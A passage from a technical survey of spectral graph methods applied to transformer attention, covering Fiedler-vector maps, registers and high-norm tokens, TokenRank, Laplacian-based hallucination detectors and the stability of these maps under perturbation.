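| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.51 | Spike |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Undetermined |
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | Object |

With h = 0.01, the sixth patch has almost no connection to the rest of the graph, and the Fiedler vector separates it from the others because cutting it off removes very little edge weight. With h = 1, the patch is a hub, with more edge weight than any other. The eigenvector that spikes at this patch then has the largest eigenvalue of the six, so the spike would not appear in a map made from the second to fourth eigenvectors, and the Fiedler vector is zero at the hub.

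Weak edges also reproduce the masking result. Suppose the sixth patch has edges of weight 0.016 to each object patch and 0.006 to each background patch, for the same total of 0.05. The Fiedler vector is then about (−0.92, −0.92, −1.05, −1.05, −1.05, 5). Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the object gets 0.02 and the background 0, so the map looks flat apart from the sixth patch. Replacing the sixth value with the average of the others and rescaling again gives the object 1 and the background 0. Książek and colleagues suggest that the hidden outlines might come from other heads through the residual connections, and say this needs checking. In this example, the graph of a single head can produce the effect.

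The normalised cut handles the weak sixth patch better. With h = 0.01, isolating the patch has a normalised cut of 1.005, because all of its edge weight crosses the cut. Separating the object from everything else has a normalised cut of about 0.33. This advantage is lost if the patch also attends strongly to itself. A self-edge of weight 0.95 leaves L unchanged but raises the patch's volume from 0.05 to 1. Isolating the patch then has a normalised cut of 0.055, so the normalised method would isolate it too.

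Small groups of nodes can cause the same problem. *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (2018) finds that normalised criteria often lead to cutting off sets of nodes joined to the rest of a sparse graph by a single edge. Adding a small constant weight between every pair of nodes, linked or not, makes such cuts less likely.

### Are the spiking patches hubs?

The six-patch result holds more generally. If one patch in a graph of n patches has the value n − 1 and every other patch has the value −1, the weighted sum of squared differences is dn², where d is the total weight of the edges from that patch to the others. Dividing by the squared length of the vector, n(n − 1), gives dn/(n − 1). The Fiedler vector has the smallest such ratio of any vector whose entries sum to zero. So if the Fiedler vector has exactly this shape, the spike must be on the patch with the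 smallest d, the one most weakly linked to the others.

Real maps have only approximately this shape, but work on other graphs suggests the same behavior. Hata and Nakao (2017), in *Localization of Laplacian eigenvectors on random networks*, showed that each eigenvector tends to concentrate on nodes with similar degrees, and that these degrees essentially determine its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with low eigenvalues should therefore concentrate on weakly connected nodes. Kawamoto and Kabashima (2015), in *Limitations in the spectral method for graph partitioning*, found that in sparse random graphs with two planted groups, concentrated eigenvectors tend to form around nodes of unusually low degree. As the two groups become harder to tell apart, a concentrated eigenvector becomes the one with the second-smallest eigenvalue, and the standard spectral method no longer finds the groups. The same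 switch occurs in the six-patch graph at h = 0.1.

Von Luxburg warns that eigenvectors of the unnormalised Laplacian are unreliable once their eigenvalues approach or exceed the smallest degree in the graph, because they then turn into single-node spikes. In the example, the spike's eigenvalue is 0.06 and the smallest degree is 0.05. A head that spreads its attention almost evenly could meet this condition even if no patch is cut off, because it has no strong groups of patches to produce a lower eigenvalue. This would fit Książek and colleagues' plots of the first ten eigenvectors of selected heads, in which every non-constant eigenvector from a router head was concentrated on one or a few patches instead of dividing the image more finely.

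So the location of the spikes in the spectrum counts against the hub account. A patch that exchanges a lot of attention with many others would have a high degree, and a patch that bridges two groups would usually have a value between those of the two groups. Knowing how much attention the spiking patches give or receive would settle the matter, but Książek and colleagues do not report it. They present the hub account as a hypothesis that needs more detailed analysis.

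### High-norm tokens and registers

The hub account draws on the finding that some patches stop representing their part of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the output tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have roughly ten times the norm, or vector length, of the others. These tokens mostly occur in uniform background areas, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours show.

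Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to see what information they held. The classifiers predicted a token's position less accurately from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones (22.8% against 41.7%), but did much better with high-norm tokens on some whole-image tasks. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with one high-norm token, 17.1% with one ordinary token, and 87.3% with the CLS token. They concluded that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

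They added registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image and that the model discards at the end. The high-norm patches then disappeared. With registers, the VOC 2007 score of LOST, which finds objects using a patch graph, rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 features and from 11.7 to 27.1 for a supervised model, but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, for a version of CLIP.

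High norm and high attention are different properties. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces high-norm tokens to the activity of particular neurons and links them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive an excessive share of attention. But Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found patches in the large DINOv2 model that dominate the CLS attention map without having a high norm. A spike in a Laplace map is a third property, and an attention sink normally wouldn't produce one because its degree is too high.

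The small model has 11 router heads without registers and 8 with them, while the base model has 17 without and 21 with them, and mostly different heads qualify. Head 2 of layer 7 in the base model meets the rule on 97.5% of images when the model has registers and on 0.01% when it does not. If router patches served the same function as registers, they would probably be rarer in models with registers. Książek and colleagues take these results as evidence that routing is a separate role. Weak edges could also explain them, because the method deletes the registers along with CLS after the softmax, so the graph loses any attention that patches gave to the registers.

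### What the router patches contain

Książek and colleagues also ran the single-token test on DINOv2 without registers. They trained a linear classifier on one last-layer token per image and measured its ImageNet accuracy. Except for the last row, the table covers only images on which a last-layer head passed the router rule (15,874 for the small model and 49,022 for the base model).

| Token | Small model | Base model |
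|---|---|---|
| CLS | 71.10 | 77.98 |
| Highest-norm patch | 43.83 | 71.70 |
| Router patch | 37.70 | 54.77 |
| Patch from the flat part of the same map | 41.21 | 47.69 |
| Random patch, all images | 43.64 | 47.78 |

In the base model, the router patch does 7 points better than a patch from the flat part of the map, and the highest-norm patch does 24 points better than that same flat patch. The router patch therefore holds somewhat more information about the whole image than the flat patch does, but its advantage could come entirely from images where it is also the highest-norm patch. If that were true of about 30% of images and it were an ordinary patch in the rest, its expected accuracy would be 54.9%. Książek and colleagues don't report how often the two patches coincide.

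In the small model, the router patch does worse than a patch from the flat part. For this model, that contradicts Książek and colleagues' suggestion that router patches store global context. Even the highest-norm patch does no better than a random one, which agrees with Baxevanakis and colleagues' finding that small DINOv2 lacks true high-norm outliers. In their test, its highest-norm tokens reached 57.0% and its ordinary tokens 55.6%.

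The probe measures what a token contains, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) tested use more directly in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, working with layer 8 of small DINOv2. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify the register tokens' five most active features. Removing these lowered the similarity of the patch representations to the originals by 48.17%, while doing the same to the highest-norm patches in the model without registers lowered it by only 0.31%. But removing the five least active register features lowered it by 47.05%, so the damage did not depend on what the features represented. The highest-norm patches were also just the top 2.37% by norm, in a model that may have no real outliers.

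Some router heads matter to the network. Książek and colleagues pruned a base model to 12 heads and fine-tuned it. Removing head 6 of layer 11, a router head, then lowered accuracy by 31.3 points. The head is therefore important in that model, but its spiking patches may not be, because removing the head also removes its update to the CLS token, which the Laplace map leaves out.

### Ranking tokens with TokenRank

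A more direct way to look for hubs is to keep the direction of attention and ask where it accumulates. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, treat the attention matrix as a set of probabilities for a random walker. From token i, the walker moves to token j with probability Aᵢⱼ. After many steps, the share of time it spends on each token settles down to a stationary distribution π, which satisfies

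πᵀ = πᵀA.

They call this distribution TokenRank, after Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages in the same way. As in PageRank, they can give the walker a small chance of jumping to a random token at each step, which guarantees a unique solution. A token ranks highly if it receives a lot of attention, especially from tokens that themselves receive a lot. Unlike the Fiedler vector, π has no arbitrary sign, since its entries are non-negative and sum to one.

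The Fiedler vector divides the tokens into groups, while TokenRank ranks them. The two give quite different results on the six-patch graph. The graph's edges are undirected, so each patch's TokenRank is its share of the total degree.

| Patch | Fiedler value, h = 0.01 | TokenRank, h = 0.01 | Fiedler value, h = 1 | TokenRank, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object patch | −1 | 0.14 | 3 | 0.12 |
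| Each background patch | −1 | 0.24 | −2 | 0.17 |
| Sixth patch | 5 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.26 |

The sixth patch has the most extreme Fiedler value and the lowest TokenRank when it is weakly connected, but a Fiedler value of zero and the highest TokenRank when it is a hub. Computing TokenRank for the spiking patches would therefore be a simple test of the hub hypothesis. It would also be worth computing TokenRank on the reversed matrix, which Erel and colleagues use to find tokens that attention flows out from. They note that these tokens are usually background.

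TokenRank has some support as a measure of importance. Erel and colleagues hid the top-ranked tokens from the attention step in the first half of the layers and measured how quickly ImageNet accuracy fell, using the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better). For supervised Vision Transformers, the area was 0.26 with TokenRank, 0.27 with the attention each token receives directly, 0.33 with CLS attention and 0.79 with random tokens. For DINOv2 with registers, it was 0.64 with TokenRank, 0.71 with direct attention and 0.70 with CLS attention. So following indirect paths helped noticeably in DINOv2 but hardly at all in the supervised models. Like the Laplace maps, TokenRank ignores the class, and it also leaves out the value vectors. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) therefore uses it alongside a second score, which multiplies the attention a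 token receives by the squared length of its value vector.

Erel and colleagues also use the second-largest eigenvalue of A, which equals 1 − λ in the normalised-cut problem when the weights are symmetric. A large value means the walker stays within some group of tokens for a long time, and they give heads with larger values more weight when averaging. For one DINO head, the value was 0.44 on a real image and 0.16 on random pixels. But the group can be a single token. In the six-patch graph with h = 0.01, the eigenvalue is about 0.67, and adding the edge of 0.95 from the sixth patch to itself raises the eigenvalue to about 0.94. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* reports that layers with a large second eigenvalue are often those where high-norm outliers appear, so a high value does not guarantee that a head has found an object.

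## Graphs over words in language models

A language model such as Llama produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its attention heads work like those of a Vision Transformer, except that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Causal masking, as this restriction is called, keeps the model from using later tokens during training. It also makes every attention matrix lower triangular, meaning that all entries above the diagonal are zero.

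The restaurant review "food cold, staff kind" shows how such a matrix becomes a graph. Each word is one token, the comma is left out, and the weights are invented.

| Attention from | to food | to cold | to staff | to kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cold | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| staff | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| kind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Averaging this matrix with its transpose, as for the Laplace maps of single heads, gives an edge weight of 0.4 between "food" and "cold", 0.35 between "staff" and "kind", and 0.05 between every other pair. The Fiedler vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. It groups "food" with "cold" and "staff" with "kind", which is a sensible reading of the sentence.

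If the prompt continues with either "Rating for the food:" or "Rating for the service:", a good model would rely on the first pair of words in one case and the second pair in the other. But the words of the review can't attend to a question that comes after them, so the graph over these four words and its Fiedler vector are the same in both cases. The vector's signs are arbitrary, so they don't pick out a pair, and neither do its absolute values, which are all 1.

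A map over a sentence can't be compared with the outline of an object, as an image map can, and even drawing the graph requires an invented layout. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of number sequences written as text, uses an algorithm that pulls strongly linked tokens together and pushes the others apart. It colours the tokens by their vectors inside the model, not by a Laplacian eigenvector.

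### What the mask and the first token do to the graph

Causal masking affects the Fiedler vector even when attention has nothing to do with the content. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to. After symmetrising, the edge between token i and a later token j has weight 1/(2j). For n tokens, the Fiedler vector is then

(−1, −1, …, −1, n − 1),

with eigenvalue ½. It isolates the last token, which has the least edge weight because no later token attends to it. The last token is also the one from which the model predicts the next word, so a spike there could easily pass for a discovery about the model. Like the map of a plain grey image, this vector is a useful baseline.

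The mask also limits the Fiedler value, the eigenvalue of the Fiedler vector. Earlier tokens can't attend to the last token, and symmetrising halves the attention it gives them, so its edges to other tokens add up to at most ½. The Fiedler value for n tokens therefore can't exceed n/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.75 for three tokens, 0.56 for ten and 0.51 for fifty.

In real models, the first token often receives much of the attention regardless of its content. Suppose every later token gives it a weight of 0.8. The first token is then connected to every other token by an edge of weight 0.4, and the Fiedler vector is zero at the first token. These edges add 0.4 to the Fiedler value. In a long text, the edges among the other tokens can add only about 0.1, so the Fiedler value mostly measures attention to the first token. Bao and colleagues avoid this by deleting the special token that opens the text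 and rescaling each row of attention to sum to one.

### LapEigvals

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, kept the direction of attention instead of symmetrising it. Their method, LapEigvals, tries to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. For each head, it forms

L = D − A,

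where dᵢ is the average attention that token i receives from itself and all later tokens.

Since A is lower triangular and D is diagonal, L is lower triangular too. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which the determinant of L − λI is zero. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so it is zero exactly when λ equals one of the diagonal entries of L. The eigenvalues are therefore

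λᵢ = dᵢ − Aᵢᵢ,

and the method can read them off without solving anything.

In the restaurant review, the eigenvalues are −0.5 for "food", −0.07 for "cold", −0.05 for "staff" and 0 for "kind". A symmetric Laplacian with non-negative weights can't have negative eigenvalues, so the usual theory of cuts doesn't apply to this matrix. A token's eigenvalue is positive if later tokens attend to it more, on average, than it attends to itself. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero, and the first token's is never positive because that token can attend only to itself, which makes Aᵢᵢ = 1.

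Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because they suspected that hallucinations involve bottlenecks in information flow. But its eigenvalues depend only on how much attention each token receives in total and how much it gives itself. If two late tokens swapped the earlier tokens they attend to, information would take different routes through the head, but every eigenvalue would stay the same.

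Each eigenvalue belongs to one token, so the list could serve as a map. LapEigvals instead sorts the eigenvalues of each head and keeps the k largest, with k between 5 and 100, which discards which token each one came from. It joins the lists from all heads and layers, compresses them to 512 numbers and uses these to train a logistic regression classifier, or probe, on answers that another language model, GPT-4o-mini, has labelled as correct or hallucinated.

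The table shows the probe's AUROC on six sets of questions. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The figures in brackets are for the same kind of probe trained on the eigenvalues of A, which are each token's weight on itself.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.830 (0.782) | 0.812 (0.724) | 0.821 (0.771) |
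| HaluEvalQA | 0.874 (0.819) | 0.828 (0.819) | 0.836 (0.829) |
| NQ-Open | 0.827 (0.790) | 0.693 (0.694) | 0.826 (0.798) |
| SQuADv2 | 0.791 (0.768) | 0.757 (0.749) | 0.795 (0.782) |
| TriviaQA | 0.889 (0.843) | 0.832 (0.804) | 0.872 (0.850) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.829 (0.833) | 0.787 (0.723) | 0.777 (0.802) |

LapEigvals does better in 15 of the 18 comparisons, so the attention that tokens receive carries information about errors. The scores come from a single training run, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. Accuracy also falls when the probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another, about as much as for the other attention-based methods.

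Later work suggests that the Laplacian isn't needed. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point out that dᵢ is a standard measure of how strongly a token acts as an attention sink. Their method, SinkProbe, uses the largest dᵢ directly, without subtracting Aᵢᵢ. It beat LapEigvals on 26 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, typically by one to two points, though many of these gaps are within the variation between test splits. The strongest sink is almost always in the prompt and is usually the first token in the text. Weaker sinks are more often in the generated answer, and adding a few improves detection noticeably.

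### Noël's spectral diagnostics

Valentin Noël symmetrises attention and averages it over the heads to get one graph per layer. Its Fiedler value measures how well connected the tokens are. Two other scores combine the graph with the token vectors. The method projects these vectors onto every eigenvector of the Laplacian and computes each eigenvector's share of their total squared length, or energy.

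- The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share that falls on the half of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. It is high when strongly linked tokens have different vectors.
- Spectral entropy is −Σ pₘ log pₘ, where pₘ is the share on eigenvector m. It is high when the energy is spread over many eigenvectors.

Suppose each token vector in the restaurant review is a single number. With the values (3, 3, 1, 1), 80% of the energy falls on the constant eigenvector and 20% on the Fiedler vector, so HFER is zero and the entropy is 0.50. With (3, 1, 3, 1), where linked words have different values, the 20% falls on the two highest eigenvectors instead, so HFER is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.64. Each score adds up the eigenvectors' contributions over all the tokens, so it gives one number for the whole text and no separate value for "cold" or "kind".

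### Valid and invalid proofs

In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) tested whether these scores can distinguish valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Noël ran the same 454 proofs, 154 valid ones written by people and 300 failed ones written by models, through each of seven language models. He then used a single threshold on one score to classify the proofs as valid or invalid.

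In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, HFER averaged 0.17 for valid proofs and 0.33 for invalid ones, a difference of three standard deviations. The best threshold for each model classified 86% to 96% of the proofs correctly, compared with about 57% for always answering "invalid". When Noël chose the score, layer and threshold on separate data, accuracy was 83% to 86%, and on a single held-out fifth of the proofs it was 74% to 84%.

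These figures depend on a change to the labels. When the spectral score classified a failed proof as valid, Noël often judged that Lean had rejected it for a technical reason, such as a timeout, and relabelled it as valid. This changed the labels of 33 to 51 proofs per model. Each change turns an error of the method into a success, and nobody searched for mistakes in the other direction. After relabelling, the number of valid proofs ranges from 187 to 205 depending on which model processed them, although a proof's validity doesn't depend on the model. In a manual audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 13.7% were incomplete.

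The original comparison also mixes validity with authorship, since people wrote the valid proofs and models wrote the invalid ones. Noël ran two controls. The first compared 16 relabelled model proofs with 16 that contained real errors, and only the Fiedler value separated them, by 1.3 standard deviations. The second deleted steps from human proofs or substituted wrong lemmas. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, this raised HFER from 0.331 to 0.378, while the invalid model-written proofs averaged 0.450. Damaging the logic therefore reproduced only about 40% of the original gap, and some of that could come from the text being shorter or less natural.

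The regularity of the text may explain part of the remaining difference between valid and invalid proofs. Bao and colleagues applied similar scores to sequences of numbers, which are neither valid nor invalid. Simple sequences gave better-connected graphs and lower HFER than chaotic ones, just as Noël found for valid proofs compared with invalid ones.

One result is harder to attribute to authorship because Llama-3.1-8B wrote all the proofs being compared. It made 16 attempts at each proof, and the method picked the one with the best HFER. The chosen attempt was correct 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% when picking by the model's own probability and 22.4% when picking at random. The signal is weaker in ordinary language. On 227 worked solutions to mathematics problems, a spectral threshold was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for always giving the more common answer.

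### Active and passive sentences

In *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*, Noël (2025) measured how the Fiedler value, averaged over layers 2 to 5, changes from active sentences ("the dog chased the cat") to passive ones ("the cat was chased by the dog"). The study covered 20 languages and three models, with at least ten pairs of sentences per language.

In Phi-3-Mini, the value fell by 0.446 for English and 0.134 for French, and changed by at most about 0.02 for the other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, it changed only slightly. Noël suggests that the English result reflects Phi-3-Mini's mostly English training, but no experiment varied the training data.

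The change in the Fiedler value correlated almost perfectly with how much harder the passive sentences were for Phi-3-Mini to predict (r = −0.976). One language largely determines this correlation, because it is far from the rest and most of the others are near zero. Noël also switched off groups of early heads, which changed Phi-3-Mini's early Fiedler value by about 0.01 at most. The heads necessarily affect the graph, but a change this small doesn't explain a drop of 0.446.

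### Hallucinations and tool calls

Noël's detectors for factual errors give mixed results. In *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Noël (2025) classified 71 of 80 statements correctly with a threshold on the last layer's Fiedler value, compared with the 50 that would be correct if every statement were labeled factual. The direction of the effect varied by model. Plausible but false statements raised the average Fiedler value from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2 and lowered it from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B.

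*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) looks for errors in tool calls, the commands that models send to external software. One score from Llama-3.1-8B caught 213 of 217 faulty calls, which the paper describes as near-perfect detection. But only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were faulty, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. The score's AUROC was 0.541, barely better than chance. A combination of five scores reached an AUROC of 0.900 on Mistral 7B.

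### Values outside their possible range

Some of the published numbers can't come from the published formulas. The factual statements in the GPT-2 experiments have average Fiedler values of 0.76 to 0.78 in the last layer, but causal masking limits the value to 0.75 for any text of three or more tokens. The valid proofs have an average of 0.547 in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, but the limit is 0.51 for a text of 50 tokens, and four fifths of the proofs are at least that long.

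*Geometry of Reason* also uses a smoothness score, defined as one minus the ratio of xᵀLx, summed over the dimensions of the token vectors, to its largest possible value. This score must lie between 0 and 1, but the paper reports averages of −0.144 for Phi-3.5 and 1.012 for Llama-3.2-3B. The software presumably scales the attention weights or the Laplacian differently from the formulas. The paper's largest effect, 3.3 standard deviations, is for smoothness in Phi-3.5. The differences between groups of texts may still be real, but it isn't clear that they measure connectivity as the theory defines it.

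### Scoring single words

LapEigvals and Noël's diagnostics both score a whole text. Even a perfect detector of this kind would only show that an answer is probably wrong, not which words in the prompt led to it.

No published study appears to have scored individual words with the Fiedler vector of a generative language model and then tested the scores by deleting words. The closest is DSMI, whose plain Fiedler vector gave mixed results when the removed tokens were words. But DSMI built its graph from token vectors instead of attention weights, and the words of a question could attend to one another in both directions, so its results may not apply to a graph with causal masking.

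Several related methods do score single tokens:

- *GraphGhost* (2025) ranks a language model's tokens with graph measures such as PageRank and tests the rankings with altered prompts, but it uses no Laplacian eigenvector.
- *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) keeps the link between eigenvalues and tokens that LapEigvals discards. It tests them as importance scores by greying out parts of 890 small images, not by deleting words.
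- TokenRank could rank words as well as patches, but Erel and colleagues ran their deletion test on images.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that averaging attention over heads is an unreliable guide to which tokens influenced an output. Their method learns a weight for each head from the effects of deleting tokens. Noël's graphs use the plain average, so a Fiedler vector computed from them might have the same weakness.

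Sinks need separate treatment too. *Contribution Weights* (2026), which tests token scores on four language models, leaves sink tokens out of its main deletion tests because removing them disproportionately worsens the results of attention-based scores. A test of the Fiedler vector would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing which group of words to delete first. Gradients might provide one, as in DSMI. The use of Laplacian eigenvectors to attribute a language model's output to particular words remains largely untested.

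## How stable the maps are when the input changes

A robust map could be one that changes little when the image changes slightly, one that changes little when the method's settings change, or one that changes when the model's reasoning changes. These aims can conflict. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) studied adversarial patches, which are small squares of an image altered to make a classifier fail. In DeiT, part of the attention moved to the altered patch, and attention rollout showed the shift. A map that stayed on the object would have looked more stable but hidden the likely cause of the mistake. According to *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), however, a Vision Transformer's attention can stay largely off a patch with natural damage such as noise or blur, so a good map should change little in that case.

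### How far the Fiedler vector can turn

Suppose a change to the image changes the Laplacian from L to L + E. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the angle θ between an eigenvector before and after the change:

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / eigengap.

Here ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector, and the eigengap is the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue. This version of the bound uses only the original matrix's eigenvalues, so one can compute the gap in advance. The usual form of the older Davis–Kahan theorem also uses eigenvalues of the changed matrix.

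In the five-patch graph from the first section, the Fiedler vector has eigenvalue 0.5, and the neighbouring eigenvalues are 0 and 2.3. The constant vector has eigenvalue 0 in every graph, before and after the change, so we can restrict the theorem to vectors whose entries sum to zero. This excludes the eigenvalue 0 and makes the gap 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.8 rather than 0.5. A change of size 0.18 then gives sin θ ≤ 0.2, so the vector turns by at most about 11.5 degrees.

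Changing one edge weight by δ gives ‖E‖ = 2δ, so raising the weight between patches 2 and 3 from 0.1 to 0.19 is a change of size 0.18. This nearly doubles one of the links between object and background, but it turns the Fiedler vector by only 2.3 degrees, from (3, 3, −2, −2, −2) to about (3.12, 2.88, −1.89, −2.05, −2.05). The bound covers the worst change of a given size, and most changes turn the vector less.

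The calculation is less favourable for the normalised Laplacian, which TokenCut, Deep Spectral Methods and R-Cut use in some form. Its first eigenvector depends on the node degrees, so it changes with the graph and we can't set it aside in the same way. Because the theorem starts from the Laplacian, it also doesn't limit how much a small change to the pixels can alter the keys and therefore the edge weights.

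### When two cuts are nearly tied

The bound is useless when the eigengap is close to zero. For example, suppose six patches form three pairs, with edges of weight 1 within each pair and 0.1 between patches in different pairs. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0.6 (twice) and 2.4 (three times). Because 0.6 is repeated, any nonzero vector (a, a, b, b, c, c) with a + b + c = 0 is a valid Fiedler vector. The map can therefore single out any of the three pairs, or put two pairs at opposite extremes and the third at zero.

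A tiny change in the edge weights breaks the tie. If the weights between the first and second pairs rise from 0.1 to 0.101, the Fiedler vector becomes (−1, −1, −1, −1, 2, 2) and singles out the third pair. If the weights between the second and third pairs rise instead, it singles out the first. The two maps are 60 degrees apart, even with their signs chosen to bring them as close as possible. Similarly, in a photograph of three similar objects, barely visible noise could determine which one the map highlights.

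The plane containing these vectors is much more stable than any single vector in it, because the gap between its eigenvalue and the next is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the Davis–Kahan theorem was originally about such subspaces, which avoids the problem of repeated eigenvalues. If we plot each patch using its values in two perpendicular eigenvectors of equal length from this plane, the distances between patches are the same whichever two we choose, so clustering the points would find the three pairs every time. Segmentation with several eigenvectors can therefore be stable on an image where the Fiedler map is not. The colours in the Laplace maps of Książek and colleagues lack this stability because each colour channel shows a single eigenvector.

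### Sign flips and hard thresholds

The angle in the bound does not depend on the sign of either vector. Yu and colleagues also bound the distance between the two vectors, but only after choosing signs that make them point roughly the same way. Without this step, a program can return a map with all its signs reversed even when the angle is zero.

TokenCut settles the sign by taking the group that contains the largest absolute value as the object, and this rule can be unstable. Suppose an image has two pairs of patches, again with weights of 1 within pairs and 0.1 between them. The Fiedler vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), so all four patches tie. Raising both of patch 1's edges to the other pair to 0.101 pulls its value slightly towards that pair. Patch 2 then has the largest absolute value, so the rule picks the first pair as the object. Raising patch 3's edges instead makes the rule pick the second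 pair, so object and background swap even though the vector barely changes.

Hard thresholds cause larger jumps. In TokenCut, a similarity that falls from 0.201 to 0.199 reduces an edge from 1 to 0.00001. Suppose an image has 46 object patches that all link to one another, 149 background patches that do the same, and ten edges between the two groups. One extra patch has a single link, to a background patch. Separating the object has a normalised cut of about 0.005, while isolating the extra patch has one of about 0.5. If the extra patch's link falls below the threshold, the normalised cut for isolating it drops to about 0.002. The Fiedler vector then spikes at that patch, and TokenCut draws its box around that patch alone.

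R-Cut gives unlinked patches a weight of zero, so separating a patch with no links from the rest would score better than any cut that severs an edge. The patch affinities in Deep Spectral Methods don't jump to zero in this way, but its colour edges can still appear or disappear when a point's nearest neighbours change.

### Changes to the settings

The most direct evidence of robustness for R-Cut and TokenCut comes from varying the threshold for drawing edges. Niu and colleagues did this for R-Cut, and Wang and colleagues did it for TokenCut. The last column counts an ImageNet image only if both the label and the box are correct.

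| Threshold | R-Cut, pointing game on ImageNet | TokenCut, correct boxes on VOC 2007 | TokenCut, correct label and box on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.33 | 67.4 | 53.8 |
| 0.05 | 80.09 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 78.29 | 68.6 | 53.4 |
| 0.15 | 77.92 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 77.24 | 68.8 | 52.3 |
| 0.25 | 76.75 | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | 67.7 | 50.4 |

The average scores change by only 1.4 to 3.4 points, but an average can stay nearly the same while many individual maps change. R-Cut's hit rate falls from 80.09% to 76.75% when the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.25. Anywhere from 3.3% to 43% of the images could have switched between hit and miss, because gains offset losses in the average. Neither paper reports how closely the two maps of each image agree, which would show how much the individual maps change.

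The threshold also seems to matter less than the choice of vectors to compare, since switching from keys to queries nearly halved the score of Deep Spectral Methods.

### Tests with altered images

No published study appears to have measured how the maps from TokenCut, Deep Spectral Methods or R-Cut change under noise, corruption or attack, or compared them directly with attention maps under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues call TokenCut robust based on accurate boxes in a few internet pictures with "noisy" backgrounds, apparently meaning cluttered ones. They do not alter an image and compare the maps before and after.

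Attention maps have been tested more, though the results are hard to interpret. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, show that small changes to an image can move the attention to the wrong region. They define stability as the share of the k highest-scoring patches that remain in the top k after the change. The same measure would work for a Fiedler map with a fixed rule for the sign. But their attacks were designed to make the classifier fail, so some of the movement may correctly reflect a change in what the classifier used. Two of their tables also conflict on the unprotected classifier's accuracy under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels, with one giving 82% and the other 0%.

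In the sensitivity test of Nishankar and colleagues, where a lower score means a more stable map, attention rollout scored 0.090 on a standard Vision Transformer, while Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18. However, the rollout maps were nearly flat and did not localise the object. A completely flat map would be perfectly stable but useless, so stability scores should be read alongside a measure of how informative the maps are.

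Flat attention could make an attention map stable but a Fiedler vector unstable. If every patch spreads its attention evenly over all n patches, every edge has weight 1/n and all the nonzero eigenvalues equal 1, so the Fiedler vector is arbitrary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that attention-based attribution was more sensitive in layers whose attention was further from uniform. The experiment used Vision Transformers with a modified form of attention, and the result depended on the activation function. It doesn't show whether sharper attention would make a Laplacian map more stable, by widening the eigengap, or less stable, by making the edge weights more sensitive.

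The features behind patch graphs can also be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), segmentation with frozen DINO features lost 76% of its overlap score on PASCAL VOC 2012 under attack, compared with 78% for supervised features. The attacks targeted a trained segmentation model rather than an eigenvector, but the results give little reason to assume that DINO features are stable enough to keep E small.

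### Averaging over altered images with DAVE

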